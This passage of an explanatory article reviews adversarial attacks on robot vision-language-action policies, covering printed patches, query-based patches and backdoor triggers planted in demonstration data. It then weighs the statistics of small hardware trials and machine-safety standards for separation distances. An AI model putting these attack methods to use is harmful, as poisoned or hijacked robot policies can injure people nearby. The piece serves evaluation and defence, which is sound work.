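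Making a pattern that works on the victim's policy is harder. Many companies will probably start from a public model such as OpenVLA and train it further on their own data. Wang, Li and Xu argue that the private version is likely to inherit the public model's weaknesses. In their simulations, patches computed on one group of tasks cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less on three other groups, where the versions of the model had different further training. This is probably the most realistic kind of patch attack, since the attacker needs nothing from the company.

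A patch computed on one model is less reliable against an unrelated one. Patches that Wang and colleagues computed on OpenVLA raised the failure rate of another VLA, LLaRA, by at most about 15 points. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues report a patch that transfers consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. But when the DURA team tried this method on π0-fast in simulation, the policy failed 26.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.8% with an ordinary patch. A patch that Liu and colleagues made without any access to π0 was more effective, cutting that model's success rate in simulation from 93% to about 24%, while a random patch left it at 76%.

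DURA instead builds the patch from the victim policy's responses, with a full budget of 204,800 queries. If each query took 321 milliseconds, the time given earlier for a version of OpenVLA, this would take about 18 hours. With a sixteenth of the queries, the attack still succeeded 49% of the time in simulation. Someone who owns the same robot could do this, as could a paying customer of a policy that runs as an online service, but a passer-by can't.

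The partial-observation attack reduces how much of the run an attacker must record, but it still needs data from inside the model, such as which parts of the picture it attends to. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card. Printing and mounting it takes longer, so the robot would normally have to repeat the task for the attack to be useful.

Hidden triggers require the attacker to have the earliest access but take the least effort on the day of the attack. The attacker has to get altered demonstrations into a collection that the victim will train on, perhaps months ahead. This is plausible where companies use demonstrations from outside suppliers or the public, since some recordings may go unwatched. Further training on clean data may not remove the trigger. In the sorting task, it still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 runs after such training.

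### Are these failures dangerous?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that most of the successful attacks only made the robot fail its task. Nobody is hurt when a carrot doesn't reach its plate, and a robot that freezes is often safer than one that keeps moving. On this view, the experiments prove that an attacker can sabotage a robot's work, which matters to its owner, but not that an attacker can make the robot injure someone.

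Security researchers can reasonably reply that a failed task shows the attacker has taken some control away from the policy, and that what the arm does next depends partly on the attacker's aim. DURA made its arm freeze in some demonstrations and move forward wrongly in others. In one photographed run in AttackVLA, a patch made the arm crash into a rubbish bin. Wang and colleagues describe erratic movements on their UR10e and call them a significant risk to people, though they report no speeds, forces or distances.

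A robot's own speed and force limits may not stop an attack. Industrial arms can reject commands that exceed these limits, but *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* points out that a harmful action can stay within all of them. For example, an arm can smoothly drop a part or insert a battery the wrong way round. The danger of a drop depends on what the arm is holding and whether anyone is underneath.

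But disrupting a robot is much easier than directing it. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, an arm pushed in random directions rarely broke the safety rule. A patch could therefore ruin nearly every task and still rarely bring a knife near anyone. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that existing attacks mostly caused aimless failures or frozen arms. They turned to backdoors because they thought these were better for making a robot carry out a chosen sequence of actions.

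The hardware evidence follows the same pattern. Printed patches are the easiest attacks to deliver, and in live tests they have mainly stopped robots from finishing their tasks. The live attacks that made an arm carry out a longer behaviour chosen by the attacker required access to the arm's training data. The attack in the knife trial was aimed directly at a person and did not involve the training data, but the trial used edited recordings and has no reported runs without an attack.

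## The experimentalists' case: what ten trials can establish

Learned robots often fail without any attacker. A policy that worked in the morning can do worse in the afternoon because the sunlight has moved or someone has nudged a camera. An experimental roboticist can therefore conclude little from a result of 4 in 10 without knowing how often the same arm does the same thing when no one is attacking it, and how much the count could vary by chance.

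Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) make this case for the whole field in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, objecting that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned robot hands and found trial counts in only 70. Of the 113, 98 defined success, and no two definitions were the same. Huang and colleagues did give the count for the knife trial, so readers can at least work out how uncertain the result is.

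### The range behind 4 in 10

Suppose the knife approaches the person with a fixed probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of exactly k approaches in n trials is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials end in an approach. If the true rate were exactly 40%, ten trials would produce exactly four approaches only 25% of the time. Most repeats of the experiment would report a different number even if nothing had changed.

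A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed count. For 4 approaches in 10 trials, the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to about 74%. The lower limit is the true rate at which four or more approaches would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

For 0 in 10 there is only an upper limit, about 31%, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence of safety.

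| Number of trials | Interval if 40% are approaches | Upper limit if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% to 74% | 31% |
| 20 | 19% to 64% | 17% |
| 50 | 26% to 55% | 7% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% | 4% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials, so precision soon becomes expensive on a real arm.

### The missing control

The interval describes how often the knife approached, but not whether the attack caused it to. Although the paper reports no benign control, we can still ask how much the best possible one would have helped.

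A control group of ten unattacked runs might have no approaches, compared with four in the ten attacked runs. Fisher's exact test assumes that the attack made no difference and that the four approaches fell among the twenty runs by chance. Of the 4,845 ways to pick four runs out of twenty, 210 put all four in the attacked group, so the probability of this result is 210/4,845, or 0.043. This is the one-sided p-value, which counts only results where the attack seems to increase approaches. The two-sided p-value is 0.087 because it also counts the mirror image, where all four approaches fall in the control group.

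At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result would be significant on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided test. The one-sided test is reasonable if the team had declared beforehand that only an increase mattered, but not if they picked it after seeing the two-sided result. Having no approaches in the control is also the most favourable case. A single one would raise the p-values to 0.15 (one-sided) and 0.30 (two-sided).

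Fisher's test is cautious with small counts, and some experimenters would instead use a Bayesian method like the one Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate, which treats every true rate as equally likely at the start and updates from the data. They compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, and found an 11% chance that the second was actually better. For 4 in 10 against 0 in 10, the same calculation gives a chance of just under 2% that the attack did not raise the rate. With one approach in the control, the chance is 7%. A control with no approaches would therefore have made the attack the likely cause, though a sceptic could still have doubted it.

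Ten more unattacked runs with no approaches would have settled the question. Four approaches in 10 attacked runs against none in 20 unattacked runs give a p-value of 0.008 in either version of the test. Unattacked runs are also easier to collect, since nobody has to compute an attack for them.

A team can work out beforehand how many runs it needs. For true rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the usual approximation for each condition is

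n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a two-sided threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Telling 40% from 10% takes about 32 runs per condition, or about 38 with Fisher's more cautious test. With ten runs per condition, Fisher's test would detect that difference only about 15% of the time. Smaller differences take many more runs. Telling 70% from 60% takes 356 per condition.

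Large effects need far fewer trials. In the test by Wang, Li and Xu, a printed patch cut a robot's success from 19 of 20 runs to 5 of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 experiments. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 50 runs of the bottle task per condition give confidence intervals for the success rate of 58% to 84% without the patch and 5% to 24% with it.

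*EnvTrap* (2026) gives an example of a control for a dangerous outcome. The attacker changes only the robot's surroundings, so that an ordinary action has a hazardous result. The experimenters ran OpenVLA and π0 on real robots, with 60 trials of each policy in a safe scene, 60 in a trap and 60 in a matched layout without the trap. Hazardous outcomes were close to zero in the matched layout. Sixty runs with no hazard would put the true rate below about 6%, while ten such runs would leave a much higher upper limit.

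Small samples can also hide a difference. *TRAP* (2026) compares two ways of making a printed patch that hijacks a robot. The first succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and the second, which is harder to notice, in 17 of 50. The study concludes that the stealthier patch largely preserves the attack's effectiveness. But the data are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 23 percentage points lower than the first patch's to 15 points higher, so they don't show that the two work equally well.

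### What retries do to the argument

The security researcher replies that an attack doesn't need a high rate to worry anyone standing beside the robot. By the retry formula given earlier, five independent attempts would produce at least one approach 47% of the time at a true rate of 12%, 92% of the time at 40% and over 99% of the time at 74%.

The roboticist can accept that retries make a low rate matter and still object that they don't show whether the attack caused it, because the formula applies equally to accidents. If an unattacked arm approached the person in one run out of ten, five runs would include at least one approach 41% of the time. The knife trial doesn't rule out an accident rate that high.

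The loose estimate is also a problem for security researchers, who need a decent estimate of the rate to find out whether a defence worked. Suppose a team builds a defence and repeats the knife trial with it. If approaches fell from 4 in 10 to 2 in 10, the two-sided p-value would be 0.63. If they fell to none, it would be 0.087, so at this sample size even a perfect defence would miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

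### Ten runs are not always ten trials

All of these calculations assume independent trials, and it isn't clear that the knife trial had them. That depends on the unit of replication, meaning what the team repeated. If the team attacked recordings of ten different scenes, each was a separate try at the problem an attacker faces. Ten runs of one recording would mostly test whether the arm can repeat a motion, and the result might be quite different in a new scene.

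Many experiments fall somewhere in between, with several runs in each of a few scenes. The design effect measures how much information this costs. For m runs per scene it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same scene. Dividing the number of runs by D gives the number of independent runs that would be worth as much. If ρ is 0, repeats in the same scene are as good as new scenes. If it is 1, they add nothing.

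Kress-Gazit and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate ρ for a shirt-folding task. They ran each policy five times from each of five starting arrangements. One policy succeeded in 18 of 25 runs. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the arrangements, but in only 3 of 10 from the other two. These counts imply a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, so for predicting how the policy would handle a new arrangement, the 25 runs were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. At a ρ of 0.6, ten runs of a single knife recording would be equivalent to fewer than two independent runs, and the team could not measure ρ because it had only one scene.

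Runs can also depend on each other when one changes the conditions for the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), a framework for simulating factory work without resets, notes that outcomes can be dependent when the scene persists between jobs. In a knife test, an attacked run might push the apple toward the dummy, which would bring the knife closer to the dummy in the next run too. A warm motor or a slightly shifted camera would also carry over.

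The usual remedy is to analyse whole blocks instead of single runs. *EAST* (2026), which tests robot policies in simulation by injecting faults, groups its runs by task, policy and test campaign. It computes one difference between methods for each block, and randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times. If two methods are equally good, each difference was equally likely to favour either one, so the reversals show how large a gap chance alone would produce. With k blocks, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 2/2ᵏ. For five blocks that is about 0.06, however many runs each block contains.

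The trained policy is also a sampling unit. Huang and colleagues attacked a real arm running ACT, and training ACT again on the same data would give a slightly different network. Testing one trained network on a hundred scenes would therefore give good evidence about that network but weaker evidence about ACT in general.

### Thirty-two comparisons at once

Security papers often test many attacks on many policies, which makes it more likely that some attack will appear to work by chance. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied eight attacks on cameras and microphones against four VLAs, which makes 32 combinations. Suppose a laboratory runs each combination ten times on a real arm and compares the results with ten unattacked runs of the same policy. If no attack had any effect, 32 tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise 1.6 false alarms on average. If the tests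 were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each combination needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The table gives the two-sided Fisher p-value for one combination, depending on how many of its ten attacked runs succeeded and how well the same policy did without the attack. Values in bold remain significant after the correction.

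| Successes in 10 attacked runs | Control 10/10 | Control 9/10 | Control 8/10 | Control 7/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.18 |
| 2 | **0.0007** | 0.0055 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 1 | **0.0001** | **0.0011** | 0.0055 | 0.020 |
| 0 | **<0.0001** | **0.0001** | **0.0007** | 0.0031 |

If a policy normally succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, an attack has to reduce that to 1 or 0 for the result to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the policy normally succeeds in 7 of 10, a respectable rate for a learned policy on real hardware, even an attack that makes every run fail is not enough. A grid of ten-run cells can therefore identify near-total failures of good policies and very little else.

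Bonferroni's correction is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's refinement compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on until one fails. Once sixteen combinations had passed, a p-value of 0.0031 would be low enough for the next one to pass. This helps when most attacks work, but not when only one or two do.

Planning the control runs and comparisons better helps more. Eight attacks on the same policy share one control, so an unusually good set of ten control runs makes all eight attacks look effective. A policy with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in all ten runs about 11% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to run a control shared by k comparisons about √k times as often as each attack, which here means 28 runs instead of 10. A team can also choose one main comparison in advance, such as whether the attacks taken together reduce success, and treat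 the individual cells as leads to follow up.

Ranking policies raises the same problem. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that comparing policies by their average over the usual 20 to 30 hardware runs is unreliable, particularly when many policies have to be ranked from one fixed batch. It also notes that comparing confidence intervals has less power than testing the difference directly. Readers who look for overlapping error bars can therefore miss a real effect. For example, the intervals for 5 in 10 (19% to 81%) and 0 in 10 (0% to 31%) overlap, yet Fisher's test gives p = 0.033.

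### Choices made during the experiment

No formula corrects for decisions that the experimenters make along the way, such as the order of the runs. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran the shirt-folding policy from four of its old starting arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from these arrangements, but now it failed all eight. If the runs were independent, chance would produce so large a fall about 0.2% of the time. Nobody had attacked the robot, but if the first 20 runs had been a benign control and the last eight had been made with a printed patch on the table, the team would probably have blamed the patch.

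Experimenters can protect against this by mixing attacked and unattacked runs in random order within one session, so that a change in the room affects both. Matching the starting positions helps too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues lay a transparent picture of the intended arrangement over the live camera image and move the objects until the two line up.

Scoring can also mislead. Three of these researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. "Approached the person" leaves even more room for judgement than "poured the ice", and someone who expects an attack to work may see an approach where a neutral observer sees a wobble. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a detailed written criterion, fixed before the first run and applied by someone who doesn't know which policy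 is running. Keeping the scorer unaware is difficult with a printed patch, which anyone can see, but easy with a replay of stored commands, because the operator can work from files with coded names.

Excluding runs changes the denominator. If the gripper had never held the knife properly in three of the ten knife runs, dropping those runs would turn 4 in 10 into 4 in 7, or 57%. Either figure could be right for some purpose, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can always report the higher one. Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that the robot had managed without the patch, which has a similar effect. If an operator makes an emergency stop because the blade is getting close to someone, dropping the run as "interrupted" removes the event the safety test is meant to detect.

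A team that does ten runs, checks the result and adds a few more if it looks promising raises its risk of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking after each of ten equal batches raises the false-alarm rate to about 19%. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checking.

### Getting more out of each run

The easiest remedy is fuller reporting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask for the definition of success, the number of runs in each condition, their timing, the starting conditions and an account of how the robot failed. The account of failures matters because policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. In their example, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first mostly failed by fumbling the bar, while the second always picked it up but sometimes took it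 to the wrong place. The second kind of failure would be much more worrying if the object were a knife.

Sequential tests allow a team to look at the data after every run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for pass-or-fail results, called STEP. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to graded scores with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one under each condition,

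X ← X · [1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the method sets before it uses the new pair. The test stops and declares a difference when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the first condition is really no better than the second, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks.

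In a knife test, r₁ could be 1 if the attacked arm approached the dummy, and r₀ could be 1 if the unattacked arm did. With ξ at its maximum, every pair in which only the attacked arm approached would double X. Four such pairs would bring X to 16, just short of the threshold, and a fifth would bring it to 32. But a single pair in which only the unattacked arm approached would reduce X to zero permanently, so N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in.

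Snyder and colleagues tried these tests on hardware data from an earlier study that compared two policies on five long tasks, with up to 50 runs of each policy per task. With pass-or-fail scores, the sequential tests needed 376 to 426 of the 500 runs, up to a quarter fewer. With partial credit for completed steps, two of the tests needed 260 and 286, about 45% fewer. On a task that involved cutting an apple, the tests couldn't separate the policies within 50 runs each using pass-or-fail scores, but did so after 29 using partial credit. On a task with a bicycle rotor, they couldn't separate the policies with either kind of score. The saving in runs shrinks with the difference between the policies and disappears when that difference is small. The tests also rely on independent trials, so they can't correct for the dependence among ten runs of one recording.

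Graded scores require fewer runs than pass/fail scores because they preserve more information, but they can measure something different. In the *RoboLab* simulations (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the policy π0.5 completed 29.7% of simple tasks and 13.5% of complex ones. Yet its graded score was higher on complex tasks (0.44) than on simple ones (0.39), probably because long tasks offer more steps to earn credit for. The same study shows a robot completing its task after first grabbing the wrong object, so partial credit for useful work is a poor measure of danger.

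For the knife, the natural graded score is the shortest distance between the blade and the person. If the limit is 20 centimetres, an attack that always brought the blade from 60 centimetres away to 25 would score 0 in 10, even though it changed every run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how to get both kinds of result from one recording. They write a rule in a formal language, signal temporal logic, so that a computer can check it against the robot's sensor data. For the rule "the blade always stays more than 20 centimetres away", the check gives a yes or no and the margin by which the arm kept or broke the rule.

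Simulation can stretch a small hardware budget further. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a few scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

For example, suppose the simulated knife approached the person in 50% of 500 scenes. In 40 paired scenes, the real arm approached in 30% and its simulated copy in 45%. The simulator overstates the rate by 15 points, and subtracting those from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 35%.

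Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They treated the object as the unit of replication. For one policy, they averaged five real runs with each object into a single number. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the interval for that policy narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching the same width with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more real testing. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72 for this policy. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the method saved just over 20%. When they restricted that policy's starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the method saved nothing.

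If real and simulated scores vary equally, this estimate beats hardware alone only when their correlation is above one half. Nobody has measured that correlation for the knife attack. Evidence from ordinary robot tasks is mixed. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared simulated scores for five trained models with published results on real robots. The rank correlation was 0.60, meaning the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs of models correctly. Random rankings would do at least that well 12% of the time.

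### Repeating the knife test with a dummy

One laboratory could combine these elements in an experiment lasting a few days. It would replay an attack computed on recordings, as in the original method, but with a dummy instead of the person and a soft replica instead of the knife.

1. **Fix the outcome.** A tracking system records the closest distance between the tip of the replica and the dummy. An approach is any run in which this falls below 20 centimetres. The team writes this down, with the analysis, before recording anything that will count.
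2. **Record 40 scenes.** For each one, the team lays out the table again and moves the dummy and the apple to positions drawn at random. The scene is the unit of replication. A few practice scenes come first and don't count.
3. **Prepare three versions of each scene.** The policy processes the original pictures, the attacked pictures, and pictures with random changes of the same size. The third version shows whether any disturbance would do. The team stores the three sets of commands under coded names.
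4. **Run them in random order.** The operator replays all three versions of a scene before moving to the next, without knowing which is which. Before each run, the arm returns to the same pose and the operator restores the scene using an image overlay.
5. **Count every run.** A run where the arm never reaches the apple counts. A run that someone stops because the replica is too close to the dummy counts as an approach. The operator may repeat a run only after a fault unrelated to the motion, such as a power cut, and logs the reason.
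6. **Stop after 40 scenes.** If the team would rather check as it goes, it chooses a sequential test beforehand and sets a maximum number of scenes.
7. **Publish every run.** The record includes the scene, the order, the condition, the closest distance and the video.

This makes 120 runs. At three minutes each, they take six hours on the arm, though setting up the scenes will take longer. If the true rates were 40% with the attack and 10% without it, 40 scenes would give a little over 80% power.

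The main analysis compares the attacked and original versions within each scene. The test uses only the scenes where one version approached the dummy and the other didn't, because the rest don't help to tell the versions apart. Suppose only the attacked version approached in 14 scenes, only the original in 3, both in 1 and neither in 22. If the attack did nothing, the 17 scenes that differed would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen 1.3% of the time. The attacked version would have approached in 15 of 40 scenes (interval 23% to 54%) and the original in 4 of 40 (interval 3% to 24%).

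If the arm approached in about 4 scenes under the random version, the attack's aim would be the likely cause of the result, but if it approached in about 15, the policy would simply be fragile. A team worried that its one trained network was unusual could train four networks and test each on ten scenes. This would need no extra time on the arm, but outcomes might cluster by network, which would reduce the power of the test.

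## The machine-safety engineers' case: danger must be measured on the whole machine

A machine-safety engineer might ask why the arm in the knife trial could move at all with someone nearby. If another part of the machine stops the arm whenever a person comes close, the policy can output bad movements repeatedly without hurting anyone. On this view, a policy's error becomes dangerous only when the whole machine lets energy or a sharp tool reach a person. A safety test therefore has to cover the safeguards that keep bad movements from hurting people, as well as count the movements themselves.

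### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers define harm, hazard and risk narrowly. Harm is injury or damage to someone's health. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a blade, a hot pan or a heavy arm in motion. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The knife was a hazard as soon as the gripper held it, even without an attack, so the attack could raise only the risk, by making contact more likely.

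A safety function is a part of the machine, separate from the policy, that limits or stops motion. Engineers build it to a stated reliability. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from a sensor, through the logic that processes its signal, to the control of the machine's output. The reliability a safety function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A knife moving close to someone who is looking the other way is high-risk on all three factors.

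Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give figures for an emergency stop that their company, Siemens, publishes as a reference design. Its sensing, logic and power switches together have an expected rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous running. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence by trials alone would take roughly 400 million hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from failure data for each component and from the way the components back each other up. In the reference design, either of two switches can cut the power, and the controller checks both.

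This evidence differs in kind from an attack success rate. A large neural network has no comparable table of component failures, so engineers usually assume that the policy can output anything, and they make the rest of the machine safe regardless.

### What the 2025 standard covers

Huang and colleagues based their safety rules on ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document about people and robots sharing a workspace. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since moved most of that document's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, a full international standard for industrial robot installations. The British version, *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (BSI, 2025), is identical, and European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

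The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO reasons that only a whole application can be collaborative. It defines the application as a machine made up of the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. Under this definition, the machine would include the knife, the apple and presumably the learned policy. The same arm can be fairly harmless in one application and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a small load that can hurt people, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

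The standard's rules for calculating a safe distance are mandatory, while its limits on contact force are in an annex for information only. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the companion standard for the robot itself now includes a method for measuring the maximum force that certain robots can exert.

But this standard wouldn't cover the kitchen robot that the knife trial represents. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can reach, and hazards from processing food or from the movement of a mobile base. The UR3 in the trial was mounted on a mobile base and was cutting an apple. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. A child in a kitchen may not recognize the danger or be able to move away. An engineer can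 still use the industrial methods for a home robot, but can't claim that meeting an industrial limit makes the robot safe in a home.

### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO/TS 15066, published under the title *Robots and robotic devices*, lists four ways for people and robots to work together.

- **Safety-rated monitored stop.** The robot works until a person enters the shared space. It then stops, and a safety function checks that it stays still until the person leaves.
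- **Hand guiding.** A person steers the arm by hand, using a dedicated control device.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** The robot may move while a person is in the area, but it slows down or stops before they can reach each other. Factories usually do this with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something breaks one of them. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some systems that track the person continuously let the robot keep working with someone about 20 centimetres away.
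- **Power and force limiting.** Contact may happen, but the robot has to keep the force low enough to avoid injury. Soft surfaces and rounded edges help with this.

The 2025 edition keeps hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting as headings under collaborative applications, but lists "monitored-standstill" among its general safety functions.

None of these methods depends on the policy giving safe commands. If a monitored stop had been active in the knife trial, and the person had been inside the protected space, the altered pictures could have changed the policy's commands without moving the knife.

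### Checking *ANNIE*'s three classes

Huang and colleagues sort safety violations into three classes, in descending order of potential harm. They present all three rules as coming from ISO/TS 15066.

| Class | What counts as a violation | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The end effector comes too close to a person while using a dangerous tool | Safety-rated monitored stop |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper is in the wrong state | Speed and separation monitoring |
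| Risky | The robot touches a forbidden object, with nobody in its immediate area | None of the four methods |

The critical class doesn't match the method cited for it. A monitored stop requires the arm to be still whenever someone is in the shared space, however far away the person is. If the person in the knife trial was in that space, all ten trials would have broken this rule, including the six in which the knife didn't approach, and so would ten unattacked trials. A rule that allows the arm to move when the person is beyond a certain distance is closer to separation monitoring.

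The dangerous class has the opposite problem: it takes speed from separation monitoring but leaves out distance. An arm moving slowly ten centimetres from someone's face could pass Huang and colleagues' speed rule, while an arm moving quickly three metres away could fail it. Separation monitoring would normally give the opposite results. It also doesn't check whether the gripper is open, although dropping hot tea on someone is a hazard.

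Damage to a wall or a robot joint falls in the risky class. It matters to the owner, but the standards don't count it as harm. A collision that causes such damage can also lead to harm, for instance if the arm knocks a heavy object off a shelf onto someone. The harm would depend on what was on the shelf and who was below, so an engineer would assess each collision separately instead of giving them all the lowest rank. Similarly, moving a pan of boiling water too fast could cause a worse injury than bringing scissors slightly inside the permitted distance.

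The paper also gives the limits as symbols, without numbers. "Grounded in ISO standards" therefore means only that the rules cover physical quantities similar to those in the standards, not that the attacked robot exceeded an ISO limit.

Even so, these classes are clearly better than counting every failed task, and simulations by Huang and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack eliminated all its task successes but caused violations of the safety rule in only 20% of runs. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack reduced its task successes by 20% but caused violations in 70% of runs. Counting failed tasks would make the attack on ACT look far worse, even though the attack on Baku caused many more violations.

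An arm that freezes is an even clearer example. DURA's frozen arm counts as a success for an attacker who wants to stop the work, but most safety functions are also designed to stop the machine. Stopping is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pressing someone against a table may keep hurting them, and one that freezes while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. Ding and colleagues describe a more basic exception, the walking humanoid, which falls over if its power is cut. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which it needs working software to maintain.

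### How much distance a person needs

Separation monitoring requires a figure for how close a person may come before the arm has to stop. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the standard term, the protective separation distance, meaning the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person. If both speeds are constant until braking starts, it is

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

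The terms are as follows:

- **v_h·(T_r + T_s)** is how far the person moves before the arm is still. v_h is their speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second if nobody measures it. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop.
- **v_r·T_r** is how far the arm moves toward the person, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake.
- **S_s** is how far the arm moves while braking.
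- **C** allows for how far a hand or another body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d and Z_r** allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm approaches at 0.25 metres a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, about 0.0375 metres while braking. Together they cover about 0.70 metres, before the allowances are added. For a light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, the formula Ding and colleagues use for C adds another 13 centimetres.

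The person's movement makes up more than nine-tenths of the 0.70 metres. Halving the arm's speed would therefore shorten the distance by only 3 centimetres if the stopping time stayed the same, while halving the stopping time would shorten it by 26 centimetres.

Published examples of the required separation distance vary widely. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e, before allowing for the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure assumes the arm stops from 5 metres a second in 0.1 seconds and travels only 5 centimetres. An arm that slowed evenly would travel 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. In *Safe physical HRI*, the arm took 0.43 seconds to stop after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so the person's movement alone required 0.85 metres.

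The Unitree G1 humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. They give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, during which a person could walk almost 1.8 metres. That total includes the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. However, their system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost and orders a stop. With that delay instead, the worst case rises to nearly 1.3 seconds and 2 metres. The robot's whole workspace measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

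With the timings in the worked example, a person in the knife trial would have to stay at least 1.2 metres plus the length of the knife from the base of the UR3 when its half-metre arm was fully extended. If the "nearby" person was closer than that, separation monitoring would have stopped the arm when it reached toward them, whether or not there was an attack.

The formula doesn't include the policy and already assumes that the arm is moving in the worst direction, straight toward the person. An attacker who fully controls the policy therefore gains nothing by aiming the arm at someone, as long as the safety functions enforce the speed and stopping time used in the calculation and the sensors detect the person. This is the engineers' best argument against judging danger from the policy alone.

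### What would stop a knife?

Force limiting makes many small robot arms acceptable near people, but it relies on contact being blunt. Suppose the limit is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. That force feels like a firm push when a padded surface spreads it over 10 square centimetres. A knife tip might touch the skin over a tenth of a square millimetre, which makes the pressure 10,000 times higher, so the arm could cut or stab someone without reaching its force limit.

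An arm that stops on contact still has time to do damage. With the reaction and braking times from the worked example, it would travel about 6 centimetres after the first touch if the body offered no resistance. Skin and muscle would slow it somewhat, but they would also give way under the blade before the force rose high enough for the robot to detect the contact.

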